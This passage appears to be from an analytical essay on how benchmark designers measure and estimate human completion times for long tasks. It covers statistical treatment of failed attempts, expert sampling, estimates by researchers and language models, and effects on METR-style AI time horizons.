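Suppose the evaluator has a second task, and only the two fastest experts from the example are free to do it. They take 20 and 32 hours, twice the 10 and 16 hours they took on the first task. The best estimate for the whole group is therefore also twice as long, about 48 hours. The geometric mean of the two experts' times is only about 25 hours, which would make the second task look about as long as the first.

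The evaluator couldn't have made this correction if the 20 and 32 hours had come from two experts outside the first group, because they might be faster than that group. The overlap can also be indirect. If Ana does tasks 1 and 2 and Ben does tasks 2 and 3, the evaluator can compare tasks 1 and 3 through task 2, though with more noise.

Using the same people also makes comparisons more precise, because their lasting differences cancel out. If four people each did the same two tasks, the estimated ratio between the task lengths would have a 95% margin of a factor of about 1.65, using Jørgensen's variances. With a different group of four for each task, the factor would be about 2.3. Separate groups would need 2.7 times as many people per task to bring it down to 1.65.

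However, if the same four people do all 20 tasks in a suite and happen to be fast, every task will look too short. Adding more tasks would leave the margin of error from lasting differences in people's speed at a factor of about 1.6, whereas using 80 different people, four per task, would reduce it to 1.1. Sharing people therefore suits measurements of how quickly agents are improving, but a claim that an agent can do 40 hours of expert work needs many different experts. A suite meant for both purposes could use a new group for most tasks and have a few people from each group also work on another group's tasks.

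The model also makes estimates less noisy for tasks with few attempts, because it uses all the tasks a person has done to estimate their speed. It can't do this for a week-long task if the only person who did it did no other tasks.

### More experts per task or more tasks

With the earlier budget of 3,200 hours, an evaluator could collect 80 attempts averaging 40 hours each, covering either 20 tasks with four experts each or 80 tasks with one expert each. The better choice depends on whether the evaluator cares about individual tasks or about an average over the suite, such as an agent's time horizon.

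An average over the suite has two sources of error. Experts' times are noisy, and tasks that take people equally long can differ greatly in how hard they are for an agent. If σ is the log standard deviation of the experts' times and τ is the corresponding figure for difficulty, the variance of the average is roughly

(τ² + σ²/n) / k

where n is the number of experts per task and k is the number of tasks. More experts reduce only the second term in the brackets, but more tasks reduce both. The table uses METR's σ of 0.78 and an invented τ of 1, and assumes that a different person makes each attempt.

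| Tasks | Experts per task | 95% margin for one task's length | 95% margin for the suite average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 1 | factor of 4.6 | factor of 1.3 |
| 40 | 2 | factor of 2.9 | factor of 1.4 |
| 20 | 4 | factor of 2.1 | factor of 1.6 |
| 5 | 16 | factor of 1.5 | factor of 2.4 |

By this measure, using one expert per task is best for the suite but worst for any single task. In its analysis of time horizons, METR similarly considers the choice of tasks the most important source of uncertainty, often a factor of 2 in each direction.

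The table leaves out the effort of making tasks. If designing, testing and trying out a task takes the equivalent of c expert hours, and each attempt takes h hours, the best number of experts per task is about (σ/τ) × √(c/h). With 120 hours to make a task and 40 per attempt, that comes to 1.35, so one or two experts would be enough. If making the task took 400 hours, the best number would be two or three.

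Using more than one expert per task helps even when tasks are cheap. With only one time per task, the evaluator can't estimate σ and so can't say how uncertain any of the lengths are. Errors in the times also bias the agent's fitted success curve instead of averaging out. The tasks with the longest recorded times will tend to include those whose experts happened to be slow, so many of the longest tasks are shorter than they look, and an agent that succeeds at them gets credit for more hours than it should.

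METR tried to measure how much noise in its task lengths inflates agents' horizons by adding more noise, recalculating the horizons, and extending the trend back to zero noise. The result suggested that removing the noise would lower the best agents' 50% horizons by about 30%, though METR couldn't rule out a reduction as small as zero or as large as 60%. This figure includes noise in lengths that researchers had estimated without timing anyone. In a simpler check, capping all task lengths at eight hours lowered recent horizons by 10 to 15%.

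For a suite of week-long tasks, two experts on most tasks and four or more on a few would be a reasonable compromise. The extra attempts should go to tasks near the limit of what agents can do, where an error in task length affects the horizon most. An evaluator who wants to publicise an agent's success on one task should concentrate on that task, since accurate times for 39 others would add little evidence about how long it takes.

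The figure of 80 attempts also depends on 40 hours being the arithmetic mean. If 40 hours is the geometric mean and the spread is 0.78, the average attempt will take about 54 hours, because slow experts go over 40 hours by more than fast experts come in under it. The same 3,200 hours would then cover only 59 attempts.

### The fastest of how many?

The fastest time depends on how many people try the task, so it is an unreliable measure of task length, even for evaluators interested in world-class performance. If experts' times are lognormal with the same centre and spread as in the example, the typical fastest time would vary with the number of experts as follows:

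| Experts who attempt the task | Typical fastest time |
|---|---|
| 1 | 24 hours |
| 2 | 15 hours |
| 4 | 10 hours |
| 16 | 5.4 hours |
| 100 | 2.9 hours |

The task and the population of experts are the same in every row, so a claim that an agent has matched "the best human time" means little without the number of people who tried. Unequal numbers of experts can also distort comparisons within a suite. If six people finish one task and two finish another of the same length, the fastest times would typically be about 8 and 15 hours, and the second task would look nearly twice as long.

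Kwa and colleagues tested how much this choice affects their results by using the best time, and then the worst, on each task with at least two baselines. The overall trend was largely the same, although using the fastest times would give shorter task lengths and so lower absolute horizons.

The fastest attempt is also likely to be one of the luckiest. Using Jørgensen's split between lasting differences and noise, we would expect a person who came first out of 16 in 5.4 hours to need about 9.5 hours on another task of the same length. The bottom row of the table is also doubtful because half of Jørgensen's tasks had fewer extremely fast people than a lognormal curve predicts.

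A percentile is a better definition of expert speed, because timing more people makes it more precise without steadily lowering it. An evaluator could name a population, such as engineers who write graphics-chip code for a living, and define the task length as the time that only the fastest tenth of them would beat. For the four experts in the example, that time would be about 8 hours. This figure is even less certain than the 24-hour average, because it depends on the estimated spread as well as the estimated centre. It also applies only to the population those four people came from.

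## Counting the experts who fail

Suppose the evaluator had hired six experts instead of four. Four finished in 10, 16, 30 and 70 hours as before, and the other two stopped after 40 hours each without a working solution. If the evaluator leaves those two out, the task's typical time stays at about 24 hours. But their failure to finish in 40 hours suggests that the task often takes longer, and how much longer depends on why they stopped.

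### Why attempts fail

An expert who works steadily and runs out of time at 40 hours would have needed more than 40. Statisticians call this a censored time, meaning one known only to exceed some value. The evaluator can learn either more or less than this from other failures.

| Why the attempt ended | What it shows about the expert's time | How to count it |
|---|---|---|
| Time limit | Longer than the limit | Censored at the limit |
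| Illness or an urgent job | Longer than the hours worked | Censored at the hours worked |
| Quitting because the work was going badly | Longer than the hours worked, probably by a lot | Censored, but with a warning |
| Lack of skill | Nothing about qualified people, if this person wasn't one | Left out, but only under a rule set in advance |
| Faulty task | Nothing | Left out until someone repairs the task |
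| Broken rule | At most, that the expert hadn't finished before breaking it | Left out, or censored at that point |

Lack of skill is the easiest of these causes to misuse. A security specialist who can't train a language model tells us little about how long machine learning engineers need. But failing a task makes people look unqualified. If the evaluator removes them after seeing the results, only people who succeeded count as experts, so experts never fail by definition. The evaluator should therefore decide who is qualified before the attempts begin.

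Discarding attempts that break the rules can also remove slow experts from the data. An expert who asks a chatbot for help after 12 hours may be doing so because they are stuck. Discarding the attempt loses the evidence that they worked for 12 hours without finishing.

When an attempt ends, evaluators should immediately record why, before they calculate any averages. They should also check the expert's explanation against the screen recording, since an expert who was lost may find it more comfortable to say that something came up at work.

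### METR's 286 successes

Kwa and colleagues report 286 successes both out of 558 attempts on HCAST and RE-Bench combined and out of about 460 attempts on HCAST alone. Both figures can be right if the other 98 or so attempts were on RE-Bench and none counted as a success. This is plausible because RE-Bench gave people no target to meet, and its 71 eight-hour attempts would account for most of the 98.

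On this reading, people succeeded in about 62% of the attempts that had a target, compared with 51% if RE-Bench is included. The 62% is only a rough success rate because the other 174 or so attempts include some that METR discarded for problems such as the use of forbidden AI tools. It's also unclear from the wording whether some were on HCAST tasks that the paper didn't use. The paper also doesn't report how many attempts failed for each reason, so readers can't tell how many to treat as censored times.

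On METR's shortest tasks, single steps that take less than a minute, people succeeded in 236 of 249 attempts, or 95%. METR had started with 71 of these tasks and removed the five that more than one person failed. That rule is a sensible way to remove badly worded questions that take ten seconds to answer. On week-long tasks, it would remove many of the hardest ones, because two experts out of four may well fail a task that has nothing wrong with it.

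### Why METR averages only the successes

Kwa and colleagues give two reasons for calculating task lengths from successful attempts alone. Measuring how the chance of success rises with hours worked would take many more attempts per task than METR could collect. They also wanted to exclude failures whose causes don't apply to AI agents. A substantial fraction of the failures seemed to have such causes. People lacked the right expertise, got bored or interrupted, or moved on to a task that promised better pay.

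They accept that this makes the estimates of task lengths and agents' horizons too low. The error should be largest on longer tasks, where people often succeeded less than half the time. If so, METR may also have underestimated how fast agents are improving.

The HCAST contributor who worried about inflated hours makes a similar objection in *Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor*. Baseliners could drop tasks that were going badly, and METR mostly cut them off at eight hours, so the data rarely include times from the slowest people. The contributor imagines one task that is equally likely to take any time from 1 to 10 hours and another equally likely to take any time from 1 to 100. With an eight-hour limit, successful times on both tasks range from 1 to 8 hours, with a geometric mean of about 4. Without the limit, the geometric means would be about 5 and 39 hours.

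These tasks can be told apart by how many people fail, but not by how long the successful people take. About 78% of people would finish the shorter task within eight hours, while only 7% would finish the longer one.

METR's principled reason is weaker than it looks, because even an interruption unrelated to the task is more likely to stop a slow expert. Suppose, as before, that illness or an urgent job has a 2% chance of ending an attempt on any weekday. An expert who needs 10 hours is at risk for two days and has a 4% chance of being interrupted, while one who needs 70 hours is at risk for nine days and has a 17% chance. The experts who finish will therefore be faster, on average, than the whole group that started.

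An engineer who gets bored and leaves after six hours hasn't shown that the task is impossible, and METR is right not to treat the attempt that way. But METR can still use the fact that the engineer worked for six hours without finishing when it estimates the task's length. In its January note on the limits of time horizons, METR accepts that counting failed attempts this way would increase its task lengths.

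### Using the hours of unfinished attempts

Medical researchers face the same problem when a study ends while some patients are still alive. They often use a method that the statisticians Edward Kaplan and Paul Meier published in 1958. Applied to expert times, the Kaplan–Meier method estimates what share of experts would still be working after any given number of hours:

S(t) = product of (1 − d/n) over every finishing time up to t

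Here S(t) is the share still unfinished after t hours, n is the number of experts still working just before a finishing time, and d is the number who finish at that time. An expert who stops without finishing counts in n only until they stop.

For the six experts, suppose that the two who stopped had agreed from the start to work only 40 hours.

| Hours worked | Experts still working | What happens | Estimated share unfinished |
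|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6 | One finishes | 5/6 = 83% |
| 16 | 5 | One finishes | 83% × 4/5 = 67% |
| 30 | 4 | One finishes | 67% × 3/4 = 50% |
| 40 | 3 | Two stop | 50% |
| 70 | 1 | One finishes | 50% × 0 = 0% |

The median is the time by which half the experts have finished. The estimated share who have finished reaches 50% at 30 hours and stays there until 70, so any time in that range could serve as the median. The convention is usually to take the earliest, which gives 30 hours. For the four successes alone, the same convention gives 16 hours. (The earlier figure of 23 was the midpoint between 16 and 30.) Including the two unfinished attempts therefore almost doubles the median.

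The arithmetic mean rises from 31.5 to about 44 hours. When the two experts stop at 40 hours, the method assumes they would have finished in about the same time as the people still working. Only one person was still working, so the 70-hour result counts three times: (10 + 16 + 30 + 3 × 70)/6 = 44.3. One slow expert therefore accounts for half of the estimate's weight. If that person had also given up, the share unfinished would never reach zero, and the method couldn't give a mean.

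Six people are also too few to estimate the curve precisely. The estimate that half of experts need more than 30 hours has a standard error of about 20 percentage points, so the true share could easily be anywhere from 20% to 80%.

To get a figure comparable with METR's geometric means, an evaluator can assume that completion times are lognormal and find the curve that makes all six results most likely. Each finished attempt contributes the probability density at its completion time, and each unfinished one contributes the probability of taking more than 40 hours. The best-fitting curve has a geometric mean of about 35 hours, compared with 24 hours for the successes alone.

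The lognormal assumption matters more when most people hit the time limit. If fewer than half of a task's baseliners finish within eight hours and the rest work until the cut-off, the Kaplan–Meier method can show only that the median is longer than eight hours. A lognormal curve would give a specific figure, perhaps 12 hours or 30, but that figure would depend on the curve's assumed shape past eight hours, where there is no data. METR's longest tasks often have this problem, so a better formula can't fully replace letting baseliners work longer.

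### Experts who quit because they expect to fail

The Kaplan–Meier method assumes that people who stop at a given point would have done about as well, had they continued, as those who kept working. This is usually true when people stop because of a time limit agreed in advance or a sudden illness, but not when they quit because the task is going badly. A bonus scheme that makes it profitable to switch tasks encourages this kind of quitting.

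Suppose the two unsuccessful experts quit after five hours because they could see that they would need 150. Since they leave before anyone has finished, the calculation treats them as if they had never taken part, and the estimated median from the other four is 16 hours. If both had kept going, the six times would have been 10, 16, 30, 70, 150 and 150 hours, and the median by the same convention would have been 30. The method therefore makes the same error as averaging only the successes.

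The two experts' reason for stopping at 40 hours didn't affect the median, because three of the six had already finished, but it would have affected the mean. If both had needed 150 hours, the true mean would be 71 hours, well above the estimate of 44.

The evaluator can deal with early quitting by reporting a range. If both people who quit were about to finish, the median would be 10 hours. If they would never have finished, it would be 30 hours. This range is less precise than a single figure of 16 hours, but the evaluator doesn't have to guess whether or when the two people would have finished.

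Evaluators could also choose some quitters at random and pay them well to continue. Even a few results would show whether people who want to quit are usually close to finishing or lost. This would be expensive on a week-long task, and some people would refuse, so the best time to prevent quitting is when designing the payment scheme.

### The hours it takes to buy one success

An employer may care more about the total hours it has to pay for to get a job done than about how long one expert takes. Suppose it hires experts one at a time, each starting from scratch, until one succeeds.

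Let p be the probability that an attempt succeeds, s the mean length of a successful attempt, f the mean length of a failed one, and E the expected total hours. With probability p, the first expert succeeds and the employer pays for s hours on average. With probability 1 − p, it pays for f hours and is back where it started, expecting to pay for another E:

E = p × s + (1 − p) × (f + E)

Solving for E gives:

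E = s + ((1 − p)/p) × f

The fraction (1 − p)/p is the average number of failures before a success. In the example, four of the six experts succeeded, so p is 2/3 and the fraction is 0.5. Successful attempts averaged 31.5 hours and failed ones 40, so the employer should expect to pay for 31.5 + 0.5 × 40 = 51.5 hours of work per success.

When all the figures come from the same set of attempts, dividing the total hours by the number of successes gives the same result. The six experts worked 206 hours in total and produced four successes, which is 51.5 hours per success. By this measure, the failures add more than 60% to the human labour behind each success.

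The expected hours depend heavily on the success rate, and six attempts are too few to estimate it well. With four successes in six attempts, the 95% confidence interval for the success rate is about 22% to 96%. Even if the average lengths of successful and failed attempts were exactly right, the expected hours could be from about 33 to 171.

The formula also assumes that each new expert comes from the same pool, has the same chance of success, and can't use the previous person's work. An employer would probably pass on the code and notes, which could save the next expert many hours, and might also choose the next expert more carefully after the first failure. Someone also has to recognise that a solution has failed, which is easy with an automatic test but may take hours of review without one.

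Unlike the Kaplan–Meier method, this calculation doesn't depend on how long the quitters would have taken. If the two unsuccessful experts leave after five hours, the employer's expected total falls to 31.5 + 0.5 × 5 = 34 hours. That total is correct provided later recruits recognise just as quickly that they are going to fail.

The employer can also change the total by changing the time limit. Had it stopped everyone at 16 hours, only two of the six would have succeeded, taking a mean of 13 hours, and the expected total would be 13 + 2 × 16 = 45 hours. That is less than 51.5, although a limit chosen after seeing the results will usually look better than it is. Because the figure depends on how the employer hires people as well as on the task, evaluators who report it should state when failed attempts were stopped.

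### How much failures change METR's results

METR's usual analysis treats each task's human time as exact, even if it comes from a single success or an estimate. In the re-analysis published on November 29, 2026, ErnestScribbler treated each human time as uncertain and carried that uncertainty through to the horizons and doubling times. The times are uncertain because METR ignores failed attempts, most tasks have only a few successful ones, and some have none, so METR had to estimate those times roughly. AI wrote nearly all of the re-analysis code, which is public for others to check.

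Including the experts' failed attempts raised the agents' horizons by 28% to 47%. The March estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 would rise from about 12 hours to roughly 15 to 18 hours. This is consistent with METR's expectation that averaging only the successes makes agents look less capable than they are.

Noise in the task lengths has the opposite effect. METR estimated that removing it would lower the best agents' horizons by about 30%. If both estimates are right and the corrections are independent, they nearly cancel, leaving horizons between 10% lower and 3% higher than published. This is partly luck, and neither correction is precise (METR's ranges from zero to 60%). Still, correcting for failures alone could make the published horizons less accurate.

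Allowing for uncertainty in the human times widened the horizons' confidence intervals by only 14%, even though a single task's length can easily be wrong by a factor of two. The increase was small because random errors partly cancel across more than 200 tasks, and because the choice of tasks had already made the intervals wide.

Errors that affect every task in the same direction don't cancel. ErnestScribbler found that an error as large as the spread between baseliners shifts the horizon by a factor of 2.3, so a 12-hour horizon could be anything from about 5 to 28 hours. METR's estimate of the spread is similar, with someone one standard deviation slower than average taking about 2.2 times as long. METR's whole pool is unlikely to be that much slower or faster than skilled professionals in general, but the best specialists could easily be twice as fast as the pool. A claim about world-class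 experts therefore depends more on who is timed than on how failures are treated.

Counting failed attempts changed doubling times by less than 10% because the horizons span so many doublings. GPT-2, released in 2019, had a horizon of about 2 seconds, and reaching 12 hours from there takes more than 14 doublings. Even if the entire 47% increase applied to the newest agents and none of it to the oldest, it would add only about half a doubling, or 4% of the total.

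The same correction could matter more over a shorter period. The horizon doubled only 3.6 times between Claude 3.7 Sonnet (one hour) and Opus 4.6 (about 12 hours), so an extra half-doubling would shorten the doubling time over that period by about 13%.

The re-analysis couldn't test whether stronger baseliners took the harder tasks, and ErnestScribbler has asked METR for the data needed to check. A stable doubling time in the past is also weak evidence about the future. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* fitted four models of progress to METR's data and found that they matched it equally well but gave very different forecasts.

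How often people fail can also serve as a standard for judging agents. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* compares agents' success rates with those of METR's human baseliners, instead of requiring a 50% success rate on tasks of every length.

### When nobody succeeds

Suppose four experts each work on a task for 40 hours and none finishes. The evaluator has no successful times to average, and the Kaplan–Meier curve stays at 100%. The employer's formula also gives no finite expected time, because p is zero.

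The evaluator has to rule out a fault in the task before concluding that the task is very long, and a successful trial run can do this. Without such a run, four failures could mean that the task needs 100 hours or that a file is missing.

If the task is sound, the evaluator can report that none of four qualified experts finished within 40 hours. This is a weaker claim than saying that a typical expert needs more than 40 hours. If exactly half of all such experts could finish in that time, four chosen at random would all fail about 6% of the time. With five experts, the figure falls to about 3%, so five failures are the fewest that support a median above 40 hours with 95% confidence. This works only if the experts kept trying, because the failures of people who gave up after an hour are very little evidence of whether they could have finished in 40.

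The evaluator can report partial progress to show where the experts got stuck. For example, all four experts might complete the first of three stages in 8 to 15 hours, but none complete the second. The evaluator could then treat the first stage as a shorter task with its own measured length. But tripling that length to estimate the full task would be a guess, since the later stages may be much harder.

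If an agent solves the task, the evaluator can still report that it did something none of the four experts managed in 40 hours, which is strong evidence of ability. The result doesn't show that the agent did 100 hours of human work, or even 41, because the experts may all have lacked one piece of knowledge that the agent had.

The time-horizon formula, however, needs a human completion time for every task. In the 2025 paper, Kwa and colleagues relied on researchers' estimates for 21 HCAST tasks. According to Nguyen and Fithian, human times were missing or unusable for 29% of the 228 tasks in the later suite (about 66), in some cases because too few people had succeeded, and METR used an expert's figure instead.

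The HCAST contributor, whose own task no baseliner completed, repeated METR's 2025 analysis without any of the estimated times, and the forecasts hardly changed. *Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor* suggests this may be because agents at the time failed nearly all the tasks with estimated times, so it made little difference whether METR rated them at 10 hours or 30. Agents that can do a week's work no longer fail them all, so the estimates now matter. Some estimates are visibly wrong. For example, METR's data listed the easy version of the contributor's task at 18 hours and the hard version at 10.

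## Estimating the time when no expert attempts the task

METR's original 2025 suite had 14 tasks rated at eight hours or more, and METR had measured human times for six of them. The January 2026 suite had 31 such tasks, but METR had measured human times for only five and estimated the times for the other 26.

The count of five measured tasks may be too high. The January suite included exactly five RE-Bench problems, whose eight-hour rating is just the time limit. METR's announcement doesn't list the five measured tasks, but if they are these problems, METR had no completion time for any task in the suite rated at eight hours or more.

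### Asking someone who knows the field

When METR has no measured time for a task, it relies mainly on judgement. According to its *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026), a researcher estimates the task's length, sometimes after consulting an expert, when no baseliner has completed it. METR may never have asked anyone to try the task, or everyone who tried may have failed. The researcher can read the instructions and the scoring rule, and may also have a working solution. The solution shows how much code the task needs, but not the failed approaches someone would try before writing it.

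METR could test this method because researchers had estimated the length of some tasks before baseliners completed them. About 80% of the estimates were within a factor of four of the length METR took to be true. For a single baseliner's time, the factor was about three. The true length of a task estimated at 40 hours is therefore likely to be between 10 and 160 hours, compared with 13 to 120 hours for a task that one baseliner completed in 40.

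An estimate is less accurate than an attempt but costs much less. METR puts the log standard deviation at 1.05 for estimates and 0.78 for single attempts, so one attempt is worth about 1.8 independent estimates (1.05²/0.78²). At $150 an hour, a 40-hour attempt costs $6,000. Four experts who each spent an hour on an estimate would cost $600, and if their errors were independent, their average would usually be within a factor of two of the truth. But their errors won't be independent, because experts who read the same description may all miss a difficulty that an attempt would reveal.

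METR's test also covers only tasks that somebody completed, most shorter than eight hours. Estimates for tasks that everyone failed could be much further off. On the other hand, METR treated the baseliners' times as the true times, and those also contain errors, so the estimators' mistakes may not explain all of the disagreement.

The test measures the size of a typical error but not its direction, because METR's error model assumes that estimates are neither too high nor too low on average. The SWE-bench Verified check by Kwa and colleagues, described earlier, suggests that estimates of small jobs can be too low, although the annotators were estimating for an engineer who already knew the code. Neither shows whether people overestimate or underestimate a week's work.

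As with noisy attempts, the tasks with the longest estimates tend to be shorter than estimated, even if the estimators are unbiased. Suppose the true lengths of a suite's tasks centre on 8 hours and vary as much as the estimators' errors do. An estimate of 32 hours could be a correct estimate of a 32-hour task or an overestimate of a shorter one, and the suite contains more of the shorter ones. The best guess of the task's true length is 16 hours, halfway between 8 and 32 on a log scale. METR thinks the estimates for most of its longest tasks are probably too high for this reason.

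### Timings from quality checks

For some tasks, METR uses the time from a quality check, the trial run that shows a task can be done. This time comes from real work, so it should be better than a guess. But the tester often works under different conditions from a baseliner. Finding and reporting a missing file adds time, while asking the task's author what an instruction means can save hours. An author who tests their own task may also finish faster because they already know the solution.

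Evaluators can correct for some of this if the tester keeps a log. If a check takes 30 hours and the tester spends six of them on a fault that the author later repairs, 24 hours is the better estimate. That estimate still reflects only one person's time, and the tester may have a financial reason to report more hours, as in the HCAST contributor's case.

### Hours reported by people who did the job

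A benchmark designer can also start from finished work and ask the person who did it how long it took. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) did this for 240 projects in fields such as game development, architecture and data analysis. Most came from freelancers on Upwork, who sold samples of their past work for an average of $41 each and reported the hours and price of the original job.

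*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues), a benchmark from OpenAI, covers 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote the tasks based on their own work and reported how long each one takes. Others in the same occupation then checked the times and corrected errors.

| Tasks | Mean | Median | Longest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remote Labor Index | 28.9 hours | 11.5 hours | over 100 hours |
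| GDPval, all tasks | 8.6 hours | 4 hours | 605 hours |
| GDPval, public subset | 9.5 hours | 5 hours | 100 hours |

In each row, a few very long jobs raise the mean to about twice the median or more. The longest GDPval task would take 15 working weeks, a figure based on what its author reported and reviewers accepted.

Mazeika and colleagues found that their projects took about as long as a random sample of Upwork jobs. This makes their average more credible, but the times for individual projects could still be badly wrong. Freelancers who charged a fixed price may never have counted their hours. Freelancers who did count them may have included time spent finding out what the client wanted or making changes the client requested halfway through. An AI agent doesn't have to do this work because it receives a complete brief. The hours could also be too low for a newcomer if the freelancer reused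 material from earlier jobs. The collection includes only finished projects, so it leaves out anyone who took on the work and gave up.

Dividing the freelancers' average price by their average hours gives about $22 an hour, compared with the $100 METR offered its baseliners. Pay depends heavily on where people live, so this is a poor measure of skill. Still, nothing about these hours suggests that they reflect how long the best people in each field would take.

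GDPval's reviewers provide a second opinion that should catch typing errors and wild exaggerations. But a reviewer who has already seen "6 hours" may be reluctant to propose 12, so it would be better to ask reviewers for their own estimate first. Patwardhan and colleagues acknowledge that the reported times could be too high or too low. They did measure grading time directly, using software that recorded an average of 109 minutes for an expert to assess a piece of work the first time they graded a given task.

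They also give two averages for the same 220 public tasks: 9.5 hours in a summary of the tasks, and 404 minutes, or 6.7 hours, in an analysis of how much time AI could save. The first may average several people's ratings, which would explain the difference. The choice affects the result of that analysis, which assumes that an expert asks the AI for a draft, reviews it, and does the whole task by hand if the draft isn't good enough:

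expected time = AI time + review time + (1 − w) × human time

Here w is the share of tasks on which graders preferred the AI's work, 39% for GPT-5. With a human time of 404 minutes, the expected time is about 4.5 + 109 + 0.61 × 404 = 360 minutes, so the expert works 1.12 times as fast as without AI. With a human time of 9.5 hours, the same formula gives 1.24 times as fast, which doubles the speed gain from 12% to 24%.

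### MirrorCode and the 2-to-17-week program

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, developed the *MirrorCode* benchmark with METR. Its programming tasks are probably much longer than any in METR's January suite. In each task, an agent must rebuild one of 25 existing programs from scratch, without seeing its source code or using the internet.

The agent can run the original program with any input and see the output. It also gets the documentation and some example tests. To solve the task, its version must produce exactly the same output as the original on every one of hundreds or thousands of tests. Epoch AI hides about a third of the tests, so an agent can't pass by storing the answers to the ones it has seen.

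One of the programs is gotree, a bioinformatics toolkit with more than 40 commands and about 16,000 lines of code. Claude Opus 4.7 rebuilt it in 14 hours for $251. The best AI versions passed 2,000 of the 2,001 tests. Epoch AI counts this as near-perfect, although its strict rule requires passing all of them. Epoch AI believes a human engineer would need 2 to 17 weeks to rebuild gotree without AI.

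That range is a judgement, which Epoch AI's public page presents as a belief without naming the estimators or showing a calculation. The page presents its figure for the most complex programs, months of an engineer's time, in the same way. Epoch AI's June newsletter, *The Epoch Brief* (2026), puts the hardest ones at "weeks to months". Rein (2026), in *MirrorCode*, announced the first results as evidence that AI could already do some weeks-long coding tasks, but "weeks-long" was an estimate.

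At 40 hours a week, 2 to 17 weeks is 80 to 680 hours. The midpoint on a log scale is just under six weeks, and each end of the range differs from it by a factor of 2.9. METR's baseliners differ by about that much. Ordinary differences between engineers could therefore account for the whole range, even if the estimators agreed on how long a typical engineer would take.

The range could instead describe uncertainty about the typical engineer's time, in which case individual engineers' times would vary even more. If there is an 80% chance that the typical time is between 2 and 17 weeks, and engineers differ as much as METR's baseliners do, 80% of individual times would be between about 1.3 and 25 weeks. Anyone who publishes an estimated range should explain whether it describes the typical time or individual times.

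A rough check suggests that two weeks is optimistic for most people. An engineer writing a program as long as the original would have to produce 1,600 lines every working day to finish in two weeks, or about 190 a day to finish in 17 weeks. A rebuilt version could be much shorter than the original, and the engineer wouldn't have to decide what the program should do. But they would have to discover many details of its behaviour by running it, and a single mismatch in a rarely used command would leave the task unfinished.

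Opus 4.7 was almost six times as fast as the engineer if the task would take the engineer two weeks, and nearly 50 times as fast if it would take 17. Both ends of the range support the claim that an agent can do some work that takes an engineer weeks, but any claim about a specific number of weeks depends on where in the range the true time falls.

There are two reasons not to apply the figure to other kinds of work. First, gotree is open source, so Opus 4.7 may have seen its code during training, and an agent that remembers part of the answer has less work to do than the engineer. Epoch AI screened for memorisation, and agents rebuilt several programs that showed no sign of it and failed on some that did. Memorisation therefore probably doesn't explain most of the results, though Epoch AI can't rule out some effect. Second, the tasks are unusually well specified, because the original program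 shows exactly what the new one should do. In March, METR's estimate of agents' time horizon on its own tasks was about 12 hours, but Cotra thought the horizon was already more than 100 hours on software tasks specified this precisely.

Timing people on gotree would be expensive. Four engineers who each took six weeks would work 960 hours, which would cost $144,000 at $150 an hour. That is nearly as much as METR spent on all the baselines for its 2025 paper, about $150,000.

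### Extending a partial attempt to the whole task

An evaluator could pay an engineer to rebuild only part of gotree and use the time taken to estimate the time for the whole program. Suppose the engineer rebuilds four of its 40 or so commands in 20 hours. Multiplying by ten gives 200 hours for the whole program. But the engineer may have spent 12 of the 20 hours on work that all the commands share, such as reading the input files, and only two hours on each command. The full program would then take 12 + 40 × 2 = 92 hours.

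The evaluator can separate the two kinds of work by recording the time at several points. If the engineer has finished four commands after 20 hours and eight after 28, each new command added about two hours. The evaluator should choose the commands at random, because an engineer given the choice will probably start with the easy ones.

The estimate would still leave out work that arises only near the end. Forty commands may interact in ways that eight don't, and fixing the last few failed tests could take days. This method works best for long tasks made of many similar parts, and badly for research problems, where someone can spend a week on an approach before learning that it is wrong. Extrapolating from the score of a fixed-time attempt has the same weakness.

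### Asking a language model

Evaluators can also ask a language model to estimate how long people would take, which costs almost nothing even for hundreds of tasks. *WeirdML time horizons* did this for WeirdML, a benchmark of unusual machine learning problems. Across models released between June 2023 and February 2026, it found that the time horizon doubled about every five months.

It compares this with METR's doubling time of seven months, which covers 2019 to 2025. The January revision's figure for models since 2023 is 131 days (4.3 months), which is even closer and covers a more similar period. The agreement is encouraging, but it isn't strong evidence that the model-estimated times are right, because the doubling time would be the same if every estimate were three times too long.

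Errors that change with task length would matter more. A language model that avoids extreme answers might overestimate the time for short tasks and underestimate it for long ones, which would make agents' progress look slower than it is.

Language models may also judge a task's length partly by how hard it looks to a language model. If so, they will tend to give longer estimates for tasks that AI agents fail, making the link between human time and AI success look tighter than it is. *WeirdML time horizons* warns of a related risk, that one pattern in its results could be an artifact of the estimates, though its author wouldn't be surprised to find the same pattern with real human times.

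Evaluators could test a language model's time estimates the same way METR tested those of its researchers, by collecting the estimates before timing people on the same tasks. The tasks have to be new, because the model may have been trained on published completion times for older ones.

### Working backwards from AI results

If tasks that take people longer are also harder for AI, an evaluator can try to infer a task's human time from how often agents solve it. METR's curve predicts an agent's success rate from the task's length, and solving the same equation for length gives:

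t = h × ((1 − p)/p)^(1/β)

Here p is the agent's success rate on this task. As before, h is its 50% horizon and β is the steepness of its curve. If an agent with a 10-hour horizon succeeds 20% of the time and β is 1, the formula gives 40 hours. If β is 0.64, as in an earlier example, it gives 87 hours.

With a single agent, the formula often gives no usable estimate, because it gives an infinite length for a task the agent always fails and zero for one it always completes. GPT-5 always failed or always succeeded on about two thirds of tasks near its horizon. Using many agents of different abilities helps, because some will probably succeed on the task and others fail.

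Fithian did the statistical work that such an inference would need, using 26 AIs and METR's 228 tasks. Item-response theory, a method from educational testing, estimates the difficulty of each question and the ability of each student from the pattern of right and wrong answers. Fithian applied it with the AIs as students and the tasks as questions, then fitted a flexible curve that converts human time into difficulty for AI.

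An evaluator would have to read that curve in reverse, from difficulty to human time. This can't work between 2 and 30 minutes, where the curve is nearly flat, because a task that takes people 3 minutes is about as hard for AI as one that takes them 25. Beyond 30 minutes the curve rises steadily, so each level of difficulty corresponds to one human time. But for the longest tasks, most of the human times used to fit the curve are themselves estimates.

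The times for individual tasks also differ widely from the curve. If the log standard deviation of those differences is 1, a task that the curve puts at 40 hours has an 80% chance of taking between 11 and 144 hours. The value of 1 is the invented figure used earlier for how much tasks of equal length vary in difficulty.

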